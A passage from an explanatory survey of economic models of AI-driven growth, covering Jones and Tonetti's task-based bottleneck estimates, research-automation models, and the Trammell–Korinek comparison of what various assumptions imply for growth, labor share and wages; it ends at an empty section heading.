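The published proof of the partial-automation condition was wrong. It followed the method of the second example, multiplying the growth rates of capital and technology and then replacing capital with technology in a chain of inequalities. In the last step, Aghion and colleagues added up the exponents on A and reported the sum as the gain minus one, but the correct sum is η + α + b + φ − 3. In their example, where α, b and φ are each one half, setting η to one gives −0.5, whereas the proof needed +1. A lower bound with a negative exponent is compatible with slowing growth, so it doesn't prove that growth explodes.

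Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof, as Charles Jones acknowledges in the annotated copy of the chapter by Aghion and colleagues on his website. The condition itself was right. Jones suspected that a simpler proof existed and used the problem to test AI models. In December 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced a proof he liked, and he posted it the next month (Jones 2026, *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*). Jones's prompt already included the threshold, so the AI found only the argument for it.

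The proof changes the units of measurement. Instead of K and A, it tracks k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ), which removes each variable's diminishing returns from its own equation. Leaving out depreciation and constants, the yearly increases are

increase in k = a^n, with n = η/(1−φ)

increase in a = k^m, with m = b/(1−α).

The product m × n is the gain from the feedback loop. Combining the two equations shows that, once a is large, it increases each year by an amount proportional to

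a^[m(n+1)/(m+1)].

As in the second example, a variable that grows this way becomes infinite on a finite date if the exponent is above one. The exponent is above one exactly when m(n+1) is greater than m+1, which simplifies to m × n being greater than one. With α, b and φ at one half and η at one, m is 1, n is 2 and the exponent is 1.5, the same as in the 100-year example. Depreciation only delays the explosion, since the feedback eventually outgrows any loss proportional to the capital stock.

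### What sets the pace of automation

Aghion and colleagues assumed a pace for automating research, as they had for goods. Trammell considered this the main gap in their treatment of research, because automation is presumably a product of technological progress. He noted that for some parameter values, growth becomes explosive when research determines the pace of its own automation, a case the chapter leaves out. The lecture slides raise the same problem. They describe the assumed pace as "just the right rate" and include the question of whether population growth might still be needed to drive automation.

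Two models from 2026 make automation depend on the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti let research automate the production of both goods and ideas, and calibrated their model to their measurements of past automation. Growth accelerates, but very slowly, because tasks are poor substitutes for one another (σ is well below one), so the remaining human tasks hold output back even after machines do most of the others.

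In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) modelled automation as the result of data instead of research. Producing a good generates data about the tasks involved, the data make machines better at those tasks, and machines replace workers wherever the machines become cheaper. With a fixed stock of capital, machines take over the last human tasks slowly. Once people can save and build more machines, output becomes infinite in finite time, even if tasks are strong complements and additional data bring steeply diminishing returns. Wages stagnate in the long run.

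The two results can be partly reconciled. Farboodi and colleagues assume that machines can eventually learn every task, so every weak link is eventually automated, but the explosion may come only after a long period in which the remaining human tasks keep growth moderate. Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth accelerates slowly, describes that kind of period. Which model is the better guide to the next few decades depends on how quickly machines can take over the hardest tasks, and there is little past evidence for testing either model's equation for that process.

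### A self-improving machine

The first three examples reach superintelligence, if at all, as a by-product of general technical progress. Good and many later writers expected the reverse order, in which machines first improve themselves and then transform the economy. Aghion and colleagues represented this in their fourth example by separating productivity at cognitive tasks from productivity at physical ones. A machine works on its own intelligence according to

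yearly increase in intelligence = intelligence^(1+ω).

This is the same equation as in the second example, so intelligence becomes infinite in finite time if ω is above zero. If intelligence initially improves 10% a year and ω is one, this takes ten years. The parameter ω plays the same role as φ but applies only to research on AI. Computer chips imply a value of 0.8, which would be well above zero, but improving AI may not resemble improving chips.

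An intelligence explosion need not cause explosive growth in output. Suppose half of all tasks are cognitive and half physical, the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is one half, and people start out equally productive at both. Unlimited productivity at cognitive tasks would then only double output, or quadruple it if everyone freed from cognitive work moved into physical work. Aghion and colleagues thought it uncontroversial that physical tasks are essential, so they expected the direct effect on output to be modest.

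The larger effect would come through research, because a superintelligent machine might find ways to improve physical work, such as construction and mining, at an enormous rate. Aghion and colleagues assumed that the yearly improvement in physical productivity is proportional to a positive power of intelligence. They said that physical productivity would clearly explode together with intelligence, but under their equations, if that power is smaller than ω, physical productivity is still finite on the date when intelligence becomes infinite. It explodes only afterwards, provided that intelligence stays unlimited.

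Suppose physical productivity initially improves 1% a year and its rate of improvement rises with the square root of intelligence. In the ten years before intelligence becomes infinite, physical productivity rises by only 20%, and one year before that point it is still growing less than 3% a year. An intelligence explosion of this kind, along with any dangers it carried, could be nearly complete before physical production grew unusually fast.

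## Bottlenecks: what could stop explosive growth

In the previous section's equations, growth explodes when machines do all or nearly all tasks and keep getting better at them. Aghion and colleagues gave four reasons why real economies might not reach that point. Machines may never be able to do some essential tasks, new ideas may become too hard to find, natural laws may prevent some inputs from improving, and innovations may displace one another so quickly that research is no longer profitable. Some of these obstacles would rule out infinite output but still allow growth far above 2% a year.

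### Tasks that stay with people

Suppose machines could supply unlimited quantities of some tasks while everything else in the economy stayed the same. Jones and Tonetti worked out how much total output would rise. As before, output is the sum of X^ρ over all tasks, raised to the power 1/ρ. Because ρ is negative for complementary tasks, a task in greater supply adds a smaller term to the sum, and a task in unlimited supply adds nothing. In a competitive economy, each task's fraction of the sum equals its share of income. If the tasks in unlimited supply had a combined share s, only 1 − s of the sum remains, and output rises by a factor of

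[1/(1−s)]^(σ/(1−σ)).

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is one half, the gain is 1/(1−s). Jones and Tonetti now prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes the gain smaller.

| Tasks in unlimited supply | Share of income | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
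| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The figure for cognitive work is based on the assumption that such work earns half of labor income. (The paper prints 1.18 instead of 1.19.) Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep doing some tasks for several decades, such as looking after dementia patients at night, rewiring old buildings and teaching kindergarten. If machines never take over such tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

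The gains in the table happen once, but they could still be dramatic while they last. In a January talk on *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) used a σ of 0.5 and put the gain from automating cognitive work at 50%. Spread over a decade, that adds about four percentage points a year to growth. The formula leaves out some benefits. Office workers whose jobs disappeared could move into the remaining tasks, people would invest part of the extra output in more machines, and cheaper cognitive work would speed up research.

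A task can be essential to consumers but not to production. If audiences insist on human athletes, sports will take a growing share of spending and measured growth will slow, as in Baumol's cost disease. But factories and laboratories don't need athletes, so the production of machines could keep accelerating. The bottleneck objection is strongest for tasks that machine-building requires, such as electrical repair.

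### What is left to discover

Research gets harder for at least two reasons. As knowledge accumulates, each new researcher has more to learn before reaching the frontier, which economists call the burden of knowledge. Researchers also tend to make the easiest discoveries first, a problem known as fishing out. An AI system that can absorb far more than a person might escape the burden of knowledge, but fishing out would still affect it. As Aghion and colleagues put it, AI might solve a problem with the fishermen but "would not change what is in the pond". Fishing out could also slow an AI system's attempts to improve itself.

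Both effects lower the research feedback parameter, φ, and the estimate of −2.1 for the US economy combines them. That estimate describes human researchers, so it may be too pessimistic for machines. The critical essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that AI could raise φ by making earlier work easier to find and combine. But in the Cobb-Douglas economy of the previous section, with a capital share of 40% and machines doing all the research, an explosion requires a φ above about −0.7, so AI would have to eliminate nearly half of the rise in difficulty that the estimate implies.

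Search limits matter less if machines do all the work in both goods and research, because a low φ then delays an explosion without preventing it. But this result assumes that useful ideas never run out. Even with a very negative φ, technology can improve forever, though each improvement takes more research than the last. If the number of useful ideas is finite, technology has a ceiling, whether people or machines do the research.

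### Natural laws and Moore's law

Natural laws already limit the productivity of some inputs. According to Carnot's theorem, a power plant that heats its steam to 600°C and cools it to 20°C can turn at most 66% of the heat into work. If the plant already manages 45%, even a superintelligent engineer cannot improve its efficiency by more than about half. Aghion and colleagues therefore let productivity differ between tasks. Even if a superintelligence made productivity infinite in some tasks, output would still depend on the others, which natural laws may keep from improving much.

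Natural laws limit how much each machine can produce, but a fully automated economy can keep building more machines and power plants. The economy from the previous section saves 21% of its output, loses 5% of its capital each year and starts with capital worth three years of output. If its technology stops improving at three times the initial level, growth levels off at 16% a year, and at four times the initial level, growth levels off at 23%. A ceiling on technology thus rules out both types of growth explosion, but output could still double every few years until land, energy or materials ran short.

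Aghion and colleagues took Moore's law as a warning that much faster computing need not speed up economic growth. Colossus, the code-breaking computer built in Britain in 1943, made about 500,000 calculations a second by their count, and China's Sunway TaihuLight reached 90 quadrillion in 2016. Computing speed rose by a factor of more than 10^11, yet economic growth did not accelerate and may have slowed.

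Computers' share of income is more direct evidence of a bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti report that this share rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in US private business in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. The price of computing fell so far that its owners earned a smaller share even as its use grew rapidly, as one would expect if σ is below one. Nordhaus's estimates of σ for information equipment after 2000 were also below one.

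The history of computing is weaker evidence about AI. Nobody knows how fast the economy would have grown without computers. In slides for a May talk also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) suggested that electricity, semiconductors and other great inventions may be what kept growth from falling below 2%. And for most of the period, computers got faster at calculation while people still did the work around it. AI matters for growth mainly if it uses computing to take over that other work, and past gains in calculation speed are little help in predicting how soon it could do so.

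### Innovations that do not last

The fourth objection concerns incentives. A firm pays for research because it expects to profit from an innovation until a competitor's better one replaces it, which economists call creative destruction. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, every innovation takes a first step that machines can do and a second that requires human researchers. As AI speeds up the first step, innovations replace one another sooner, so firms have less reason to pay for the second.

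Suppose an innovation earns a firm $10 million a year and lasts ten years on average, and the interest rate is 5%. The innovation is then worth about $67 million. If its average life falls to one month, it is worth about $0.8 million, and no firm will spend $5 million on human research to get it. Aghion and colleagues concluded that AI could slow growth or even end it if some research still needs people.

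The same arithmetic suggests that growth need not end. If firms stop hiring researchers, the human step takes longer, so existing innovations survive longer and research becomes profitable again. Creative destruction may therefore limit how fast innovations arrive without stopping them. The problem would disappear if machines could do both steps. Governments could also pay for research that firms find unprofitable.

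*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models how competition changes the kind of research firms do. Firms choose between combining closely related ideas, which is easier, and combining distant ones, which is riskier but leads to more radical innovations. Under some conditions, a little automation of research encourages radical work, but more automation pushes firms back toward incremental work because competitors would replace a radical innovation too soon. As automation increases, knowledge may still grow faster because innovations come more often, or its growth may rise and then fall.

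Bazzichi and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether AI narrows research. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. But Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures, led to more basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown.

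### Where past growth came from

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much bottlenecks have mattered in the past. In their model, a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. As machines improve and wages rise, the firm switches from the worker to the machine once the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine keeps improving while people hardly do.

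Growth in total factor productivity then has two parts:

baseline growth + capital share × (growth of machine productivity − growth of labor productivity).

The baseline is people getting better at their tasks plus all other sources of productivity growth. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti put the baseline at −0.1% a year, the capital share at 35% and the gap between machines and people at 3.6 percentage points a year. Together these give actual productivity growth of 1.2% a year. At a gap of 3.6 points, a machine's output relative to a worker's doubles in about twenty years. The gap was 3.2 points in agriculture, 3.8 in software, 5.5 in motor vehicles, 8.5 in retail and 9.5 in computers.

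To calculate the gap, they started from the growth in labor-augmenting productivity, which was 2.3% a year. Automation raises this measure by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. Machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and dividing that rate by 1 − σ puts automation's contribution at 2.4% a year, slightly more than the total. That leaves almost no growth to attribute to people getting better at their tasks, so the rest of productivity growth must come from better machines.

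In this calculation, Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks used at least as much labor as the average remaining task. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard is often easy for machines, and vice versa. If the assumption holds, their figures are lower bounds on the gap.

The greatest weakness is the automation rate, which came from ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti had it list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. By these estimates, 33% of tasks in private business were automated in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In the January version of the paper, they called this method the "weak link" in their results. If the true automation rate were half as high, the gap would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The gap also depends on σ. The January version used 0.5 and reported a gap of at least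 5 points, and the March version used 0.3 and lowered this to 3.

One finding that doesn't depend on ChatGPT is that the productivity of capital, as conventionally measured, fell by 1.0% a year between 1950 and 2023, even though machines improved. The task model can explain this fall because automation spreads capital over more tasks.

Jones and Tonetti also estimated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. This supports the warning from Moore's law, since better machines would have achieved little by doing only the same tasks. It also explains why AI might have a larger effect than faster computers did, if it lets machines do many new tasks.

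### Simulating the next decades

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti made automation depend on research. Firms and governments spend a constant fraction of output on producing ideas, which improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. The model sets φ at −2 and assumes 1% population growth.

The first simulation continues the pattern of US private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the long run, growth explodes if machines eventually take over every task, but falls toward 0.5% if 3% of tasks always need people. Income follows almost the same path in both cases for the next 75 years, so data from that period would hardly help to distinguish them.

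In a third case, the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it. Growth then rises extremely slowly toward 19% a year, just below Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity.

In the second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones called this path "Moore's Law Everywhere" in the slides for his May talk, where he gave higher growth figures of 4.7%, 7.3% and 13.0%. Even on this path, growth is below Nordhaus's threshold in 2040.

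In the working paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concluded that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links, although he thinks serious harm could come sooner.

### Explosive growth despite bottlenecks

The main opposing model treats AI research as a sector of its own. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector can speed up research in others, and higher output funds more research. These two feedback loops strengthen each other, and growth becomes explosive if together they outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

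Growth can explode in a network of sectors even if it could not in any sector alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI software leads to a further 0.8% improvement in software. By itself this loop dies out, as the next gains are 0.64%, 0.51% and so on. Now suppose that each 1% improvement in software also improves chips by 0.6%, and each 1% improvement in chips improves software by 0.6%. After the first 0.8%, the successive gains in software become 1.0%, 1.1% and 1.2%, and they keep growing. Jones and Tonetti's model cannot represent this because it has only one stock of ideas for the whole economy.

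Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When machines do all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks do not prevent the singularity if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

The difference between six years and several decades is smaller than it looks, because the simulations start from different points. Jones and Tonetti's starts from today's economy, while Davidson and colleagues' starts when machines already do all software research. An economy could follow Jones and Tonetti's slow path until that point and then accelerate suddenly.

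Other recent work examines bottlenecks within AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a need for people, computing or data can break the loop in which AI improves AI, but that higher output can pay for more computing and data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the task-based model with computing in place of capital. It distinguishes AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. Greater efficiency is like having more researchers of the same ability, so running more copies of a system cannot make up for a research skill it lacks. Models without this distinction imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo the leading AI researcher Alec Radford, which the paper treats as implausible.

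### How easily one task replaces another

Jones and Tonetti based their σ of 0.3 on studies of capital and labor. Gechert and colleagues' review of many such studies supports a mean of 0.3, and two recent papers found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Firms in these studies could respond to prices by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labor look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. The σ between tasks should therefore be lower than the measured value.

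These studies describe an economy in which people still do much of the work, and they do not measure substitution between the tasks of AI research. Even for the economy as a whole, small differences matter. In an approximate formula that Jones and Tonetti give, the feedback between automation and ideas becomes explosive when

0.5% + (automation rate)/(1−σ) is greater than 3%,

where 0.5% is the yearly improvement in human work and 3% is the initial growth of total output. With σ at 0.3, machines must take over more than 1.75% of the remaining tasks each year. The estimated rate is 1.7%, just below that. With σ at 0.5, the threshold falls to 1.25%, well below the estimate. Accordingly, the main simulation in January eventually exploded, whereas the comparable one in March did not.

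The near-term forecast changes much less. In the January forecast, income in 2060 was 19% above the constant-growth path instead of 13%. The slow start is therefore more reliable than the model's forecasts for the distant future, at least if automation continues at roughly its historical pace.

### How fast machines take over the rest

By Jones and Tonetti's measure, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, people will still do about 10% in 2060, and their share will never quite reach zero. But if machines take over the same number of percentage points of all tasks each year, the bottleneck will eventually disappear. Machines' share rose by 48 percentage points between 1950 and 2023, and at that pace they would do all the tasks by about 2052.

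The historical record supports the slower reading. Machines took over 22 percentage points of tasks between 1950 and 1975, 17 in the next quarter century and 9 from 2000 to 2023, as one would expect if the easiest tasks are automated first. Jones also points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the US defense research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists now than there were then, and they earn more, because their job involves much more than reading scans.

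But the data end in 2023 for private business and in 2017 for computers, software, cars and retail, so they contain almost no information about current AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* argues that there is "nothing particularly 'AI' about the model" and that its parameters may change as AI advances. Earlier machines usually had to be designed for each task. If one AI system can learn many jobs, tasks that would once have taken decades to automate separately could be automated within a few years of one another.

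The essay also criticizes the assumption that new ideas improve machines at every task by the same proportion. As human tasks become scarcer, they earn more, so firms have more reason to direct research at those tasks. The essay also suggests treating AI agents as digital workers, whose number can grow much faster than the human workforce. Either change would speed up automation. The essay acknowledges that such changes are much easier to propose than to model. However, the research network of Davidson and colleagues does separate AI research from other research, as the essay recommends.

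According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research. The time saved on a whole project depends largely on the tasks that AI still does poorly.

Suppose a project takes ten hours of monitoring an AI model's training and ten hours of writing the code that serves the model to users. If agents could do 80% of the monitoring and 25% of the coding without human help, people would still have to work 9.5 of the original 20 hours. Automating all the monitoring would save only another two hours, because the other 7.5 hours are coding.

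The reported speedups are some evidence that automation will be fast, but they don't show how soon machines could do all of the research. The tasks agents still fail at may be essential or merely inconvenient, and the last of them may take months or decades to automate.

### Going around the old tasks

Firms can sometimes replace a whole process instead of automating every task in it. Digital cameras, for example, removed the need to develop film. If AI lets firms redesign work in this way, a task that looks like a weak link today may disappear.

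Jones and Tonetti keep a fixed list of tasks and treat new methods as better ways of doing them. In their example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. The fixed list can accommodate digital cameras if the task is "take a picture", but not if it is "develop the film". How far new technology can bypass tasks in the model therefore depends on how broadly one defines them.

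The measurements probably miss some of the bypassing that has already happened. For the car industry, the ChatGPT prompt covered only tasks that people performed in 1950 and that production still requires. This excluded tasks that have since disappeared, so the estimates may understate how quickly industries got rid of human work. But it also excluded new tasks that people took on after 1950, which would make automation look slower. Jones and Tonetti say new tasks could easily reduce output in their model, since each is another potential weak link. If AI creates such tasks, for example checking what machines produce, firms could bypass many old bottlenecks and still depend on people.

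## The Trammell–Korinek survey: which assumptions lead to which future

By 2020, economists had published models in which AI makes growth explode, models in which growth stays near 2% a year, and at least one in which better robots make later generations poorer. The models differed in notation, in what they counted as capital and in what they assumed AI would do, so it was hard to tell why their results disagreed. To find out why, Trammell and Korinek rewrote the models in a common notation, simplified several of them, and worked out what each one implies in the long run for output growth, wages and labor's share of income.

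In Nordhaus's simulation, pay rises while labor's share of income vanishes. But pay can also fall as the labor share shrinks. For example, if output per worker rises a hundredfold while the labor share falls from 60% to 0.3%, pay halves.

### Assumptions and outcomes

In some of the models, such as Nordhaus's, AI raises the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labor throughout the economy. In others, machines take over tasks one by one, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues, or do research. The table summarizes the main results from the 2023 and 2025 versions of the survey.

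| Assumption | Long-run growth | Labor share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines improve, but σ stays below one | Unchanged | Rises toward 100% | Somewhat higher |
| σ rises above one, machines don't improve | Permanently faster | Vanishes | Rise more slowly than output |
| σ rises above one, machines keep improving | Type I explosion | Vanishes | Rise at an accelerating rate |
| Machines replace workers perfectly and keep improving | Type I explosion | Vanishes | Stagnate |
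| The same, but land earns a constant share of income | Permanently faster | Vanishes | Fall toward zero |
| Machines replace workers perfectly, but land is an essential bottleneck | Unchanged | Vanishes | Fall toward zero |
| Machines build machines, but consumer goods still need workers (σ = 1) | Permanently faster, or Type I if machines improve | Stable | Rise with consumption |
| Tasks are complements and machines take over a constant fraction of those left | Permanently faster | Stable | Rise with output |
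| Machines do only research, and ideas get harder to find quickly | Slightly faster if population grows | Stable | Rise with output |
| Machines do only research, and ideas get harder to find slowly | Type II explosion | Stable | Rise with output |
| Machines do all production and research | Type II explosion | Vanishes | Up or down |

Growth and the labor share depend mostly on whether machines can replace workers in making goods. Wages are much less predictable, and differ even between rows with the same growth and labor share. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) likewise traces the disagreement among later models to their assumptions about which tasks machines can do, how strongly inputs complement each other and what drives innovation, not just to different forecasts.

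The case in which machines build machines is the main exception to the rule that fast growth eliminates labor's share of income. Suppose the stock of machines grows 30% a year with no human help, and consumer goods have a Cobb-Douglas production function with an exponent of one third on capital. Consumption then grows 10% a year, and workers keep two thirds of the income from making consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek put little weight on this case because it requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) in consumer goods to be exactly one. If σ were higher, labor's share would vanish, and if it were lower, labor would limit consumption.

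Machines can multiply like this only if they meet a condition that Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray named after John von Neumann, who studied self-replicating machines. A unit of robot work used to make robots must produce more than one new unit. If it can't, because robot factories still need people, robots raise output to a higher ceiling but cannot keep it growing. The Stanford tracker's measure of capital's share along the electronics supply chain is meant to show how close industry is to meeting such a condition.

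### A worked case

The simplest route to permanently faster growth needs no new ideas and no research by machines. Take the constant-elasticity production function with a weight of a on capital:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

If σ is 2, ρ is one half, and for a single worker the function becomes

Y = [a√K + (1−a)]².

If a is 0.5, then as machines multiply, output approaches a² × K, or a quarter of the number of machines, as in the AK economy described earlier. An economy that saves 40% of its output then adds 0.4 × ¼ = 10% to its machines each year and loses 5% to wear, so output grows at 5% a year in the long run without technical progress or population growth.

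Each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which here is (1−a) × √Y. Pay rises with the square root of output, so it grows half as fast, at 2.5% a year. The labor share is pay divided by output, (1−a)/√Y, which shrinks 2.5% a year and approaches zero.

With σ at one half, the same economy would stop growing once it had 15 machines per worker. The next table starts from that point, just after AI has raised σ to 2.

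| Years | Growth of output | Output relative to the start | Pay relative to the start | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6% | 1 | 1 | 21% |
| 25 | 6.3% | 6 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 50 | 5.6% | 27 | 5.2 | 4% |
| 100 | 5.2% | 380 | 20 | 1% |
| Limit | 5.0% | – | – | 0% |

Growth slows toward 5% because each machine produces more while machines are still scarce. This is not an economic singularity, since the growth rate never rises.

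If a is 0.8 instead, output approaches 0.64 units per machine and long-run growth is 0.4 × 0.64 − 0.05, or 20.6% a year. That is above Nordhaus's threshold, although the rate is again constant. Pay grows 10.3% a year in the long run, but it falls at first because a higher weight on capital means a lower weight on labor. In an economy with 100 machines per worker, raising a from 0.5 to 0.8 immediately cuts pay by 40%, and workers regain their old wage in about five years.

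A σ above one is not enough for lasting growth. If people saved 20% of output instead of 40%, with σ at 2 and a at 0.5, new machines would eventually only replace worn-out ones, and growth would fade to zero. The next table varies σ while holding saving at 40% and a at 0.5.

| σ | Long-run growth of output | Long-run growth of pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 3.0% |
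| 10 | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Perfect substitutes | 15.0% | 0% |

Easier substitution between machines and workers helps workers at first, because output grows faster and machines still make workers more productive. Once the elasticity of substitution (σ) passes about 3, easier substitution hurts them, because the boost to their productivity shrinks faster than output growth rises. With perfect substitutes, machines no longer make workers more productive, so pay stays constant while output doubles every five years.

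Growth of this kind is unusual for an economy but not for things that copy themselves. In the Hear This Idea interview *Phil Trammell on Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2021), Trammell pointed out that mould in a Petri dish also grows faster than 2% a year.

### Could lower saving stop the growth?

These results assume that people keep saving the same fraction of output. Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff dropped that assumption. In their model, robots make later generations poorer because income shifts from young savers to old spenders, as Benzell also described. In Trammell and Korinek's simplified version, doubling the productivity of robots cuts wages by 29%, and output ends up lower. At present, however, people who live mainly on capital income save more than people who live on wages, so a shift from wages to capital income would probably raise total saving.

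In the 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek added an argument that saving could not fall fast enough to prevent acceleration if machines kept improving. The return on investment would keep rising, so each dollar saved would buy more and more future consumption. People would stop responding to the rising return only if extra consumption lost its value quickly enough as they grew richer. The argument applies to investors who plan far ahead, so it does not rule out Sachs and Kotlikoff's result, in which the old spend their capital before they die.

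### How wages can fall

In an economy with only capital and labor, more or better machines cannot reduce the average wage. This holds for any production function with constant returns to scale, where doubling both inputs doubles output. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once people have built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, existing workers gain on average, although those who compete most directly with the newcomers may lose.

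Land changes this result because nobody can make more of it. Doubling the number of people and machines then less than doubles output, so robots can crowd workers in the same way that a growing population crowds farmland. The survey includes two versions of Hanson's model that show how large the effect can be. Suppose the exponents in a Cobb-Douglas function are 0.3 for equipment, 0.6 for labor and 0.1 for land, and technology improves 2% a year. Before robots are cheap enough to replace workers, output and wages both grow about 0.9% a year. Afterwards the result depends on what improves:

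| What improves 2% a year | Growth of output | Growth of robot and human labor combined | Growth of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and robots | 18% | 20% | −2% |
| Equipment only | 6% | 6% | 0% |

In the first row, the supply of labor grows faster than output, so each unit of labor earns less. Wages fall by 2% a year even though the economy doubles in size about every four years.

This example assumes that robots are perfect substitutes for people. If they are imperfect substitutes and all technical progress improves machines, wages fall only when σ is greater than one divided by land's share of income. Trammell and Korinek put the share of all natural resources below 5%, so the threshold is above 20. Scarce land would therefore reduce average wages only if machines and people were almost interchangeable.

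Scarce skills could reduce some people's pay much sooner, because the same equation applies if a skill that others cannot learn takes the place of land. If people with that skill earn 40% of all income, everyone else's pay falls once σ between machines and the remaining workers exceeds 2.5. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar result with ordinary physical capital as the third input. When σ is between one and about 3, more AI lowers labor's share of income but raises wages. Above about 3, it lowers both. The calculation covers only the direct effect on the labor market, and pay should be higher if people respond by building more ordinary capital.

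A harder limit arises if land or energy is essential and other inputs cannot easily replace it. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz showed that output then reaches a ceiling, landowners eventually receive nearly all income, and wages fall to zero. Trammell and Korinek consider such a limit unlikely in the foreseeable future. Natural resources' share of income is not clearly rising, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth.

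An explosive economy could use up that margin quickly. If energy use grew in step with output at 20% a year, it would multiply five-thousandfold in about 47 years. Resources may also have stayed cheap only because people kept finding ways to use less of them. Studies that Trammell and Korinek cite find that other inputs replace energy poorly in the short run and much better over longer periods. An economy growing that fast would have less time to adapt.

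Even without a land constraint, wages can fall if technology draws capital away from workers. Trammell and Korinek call such progress "labor-depleting" and illustrate it with an economy in which robots work alone in one sector while people use equipment in another. Investors divide capital between the sectors so that both earn the same return. If robots become twice as productive, investors move capital out of the human sector until equipment there also earns twice as much. With an exponent of one third on equipment, each worker then has about 35% as much equipment as before, and wages fall 29%. Accumulating more capital does not raise wages, because the extra capital goes to robots, whose return stays the same however many there are.

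The direction of technical change therefore matters as much as its speed. In this example, wages rise only if productivity in the human sector grows more than half as fast as the productivity of robots. If robot productivity grows 10% a year, human-sector productivity must grow more than 5% a year for wages to rise.

Even so, spending on human work need not approach zero. Trammell and Korinek observe that horses do a much smaller share of work than they once did, but total real spending on them has not disappeared. This comparison concerns total spending, not how much each horse earns for its work. Korinek expects people to keep some jobs because customers value having a human do them, for example in childcare, sports, the arts and religious services.

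### Automation that rising wages cause

In most of the survey's models, AI improves for reasons outside the model. The 2025 revision also covers an economy in which robots never get better or cheaper, but firms eventually build them because the economy grows richer. Robots that can do any job are possible from the start but too expensive at first. General technical progress raises wages but not the price of a robot, so replacing a worker becomes more attractive each year.

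If capital earns one third of income, firms start to build robots once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot that can do one person's work. With $400,000 of capital per worker, firms would build robots that cost less than $800,000. A robot that costs $8 million would not be worth building at first, but if capital per worker grew 2% a year, firms would start building it after about 116 years.

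Once they do, output accelerates and labor's share falls toward zero. Wages can still rise, but only if robots improve less than three times as fast as technology in general. Trammell and Korinek conclude that a period of rapid growth and a falling labor share will probably come at some point, whether or not signs of it appear in present data, and that it would be difficult to steer technology away from this outcome permanently. This conclusion depends on machines being able to do every job at some finite cost. If a few essential tasks always need people, as in one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, rising wages alone will not remove the bottleneck.

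New kinds of work would protect workers from automation only temporarily, because people have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, and machines that reproduced all of them could do the new jobs too. Until then, new tasks make automation harder to predict. Trammell and Korinek warn that someone who extrapolates from a fixed list of today's occupations may underestimate how much work is left to automate.

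Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated an economy in which machines take over the last tasks at a finite date. Wages rise for a while, then fall and stagnate at a low level. Trammell and Korinek regard the initial rise as robust, because automation makes the remaining workers more productive as long as tasks are complements. The low final wage is less certain, because different formulas can fit the data from an economy that still needs workers but imply very different wages after full automation.

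### Automating research alone

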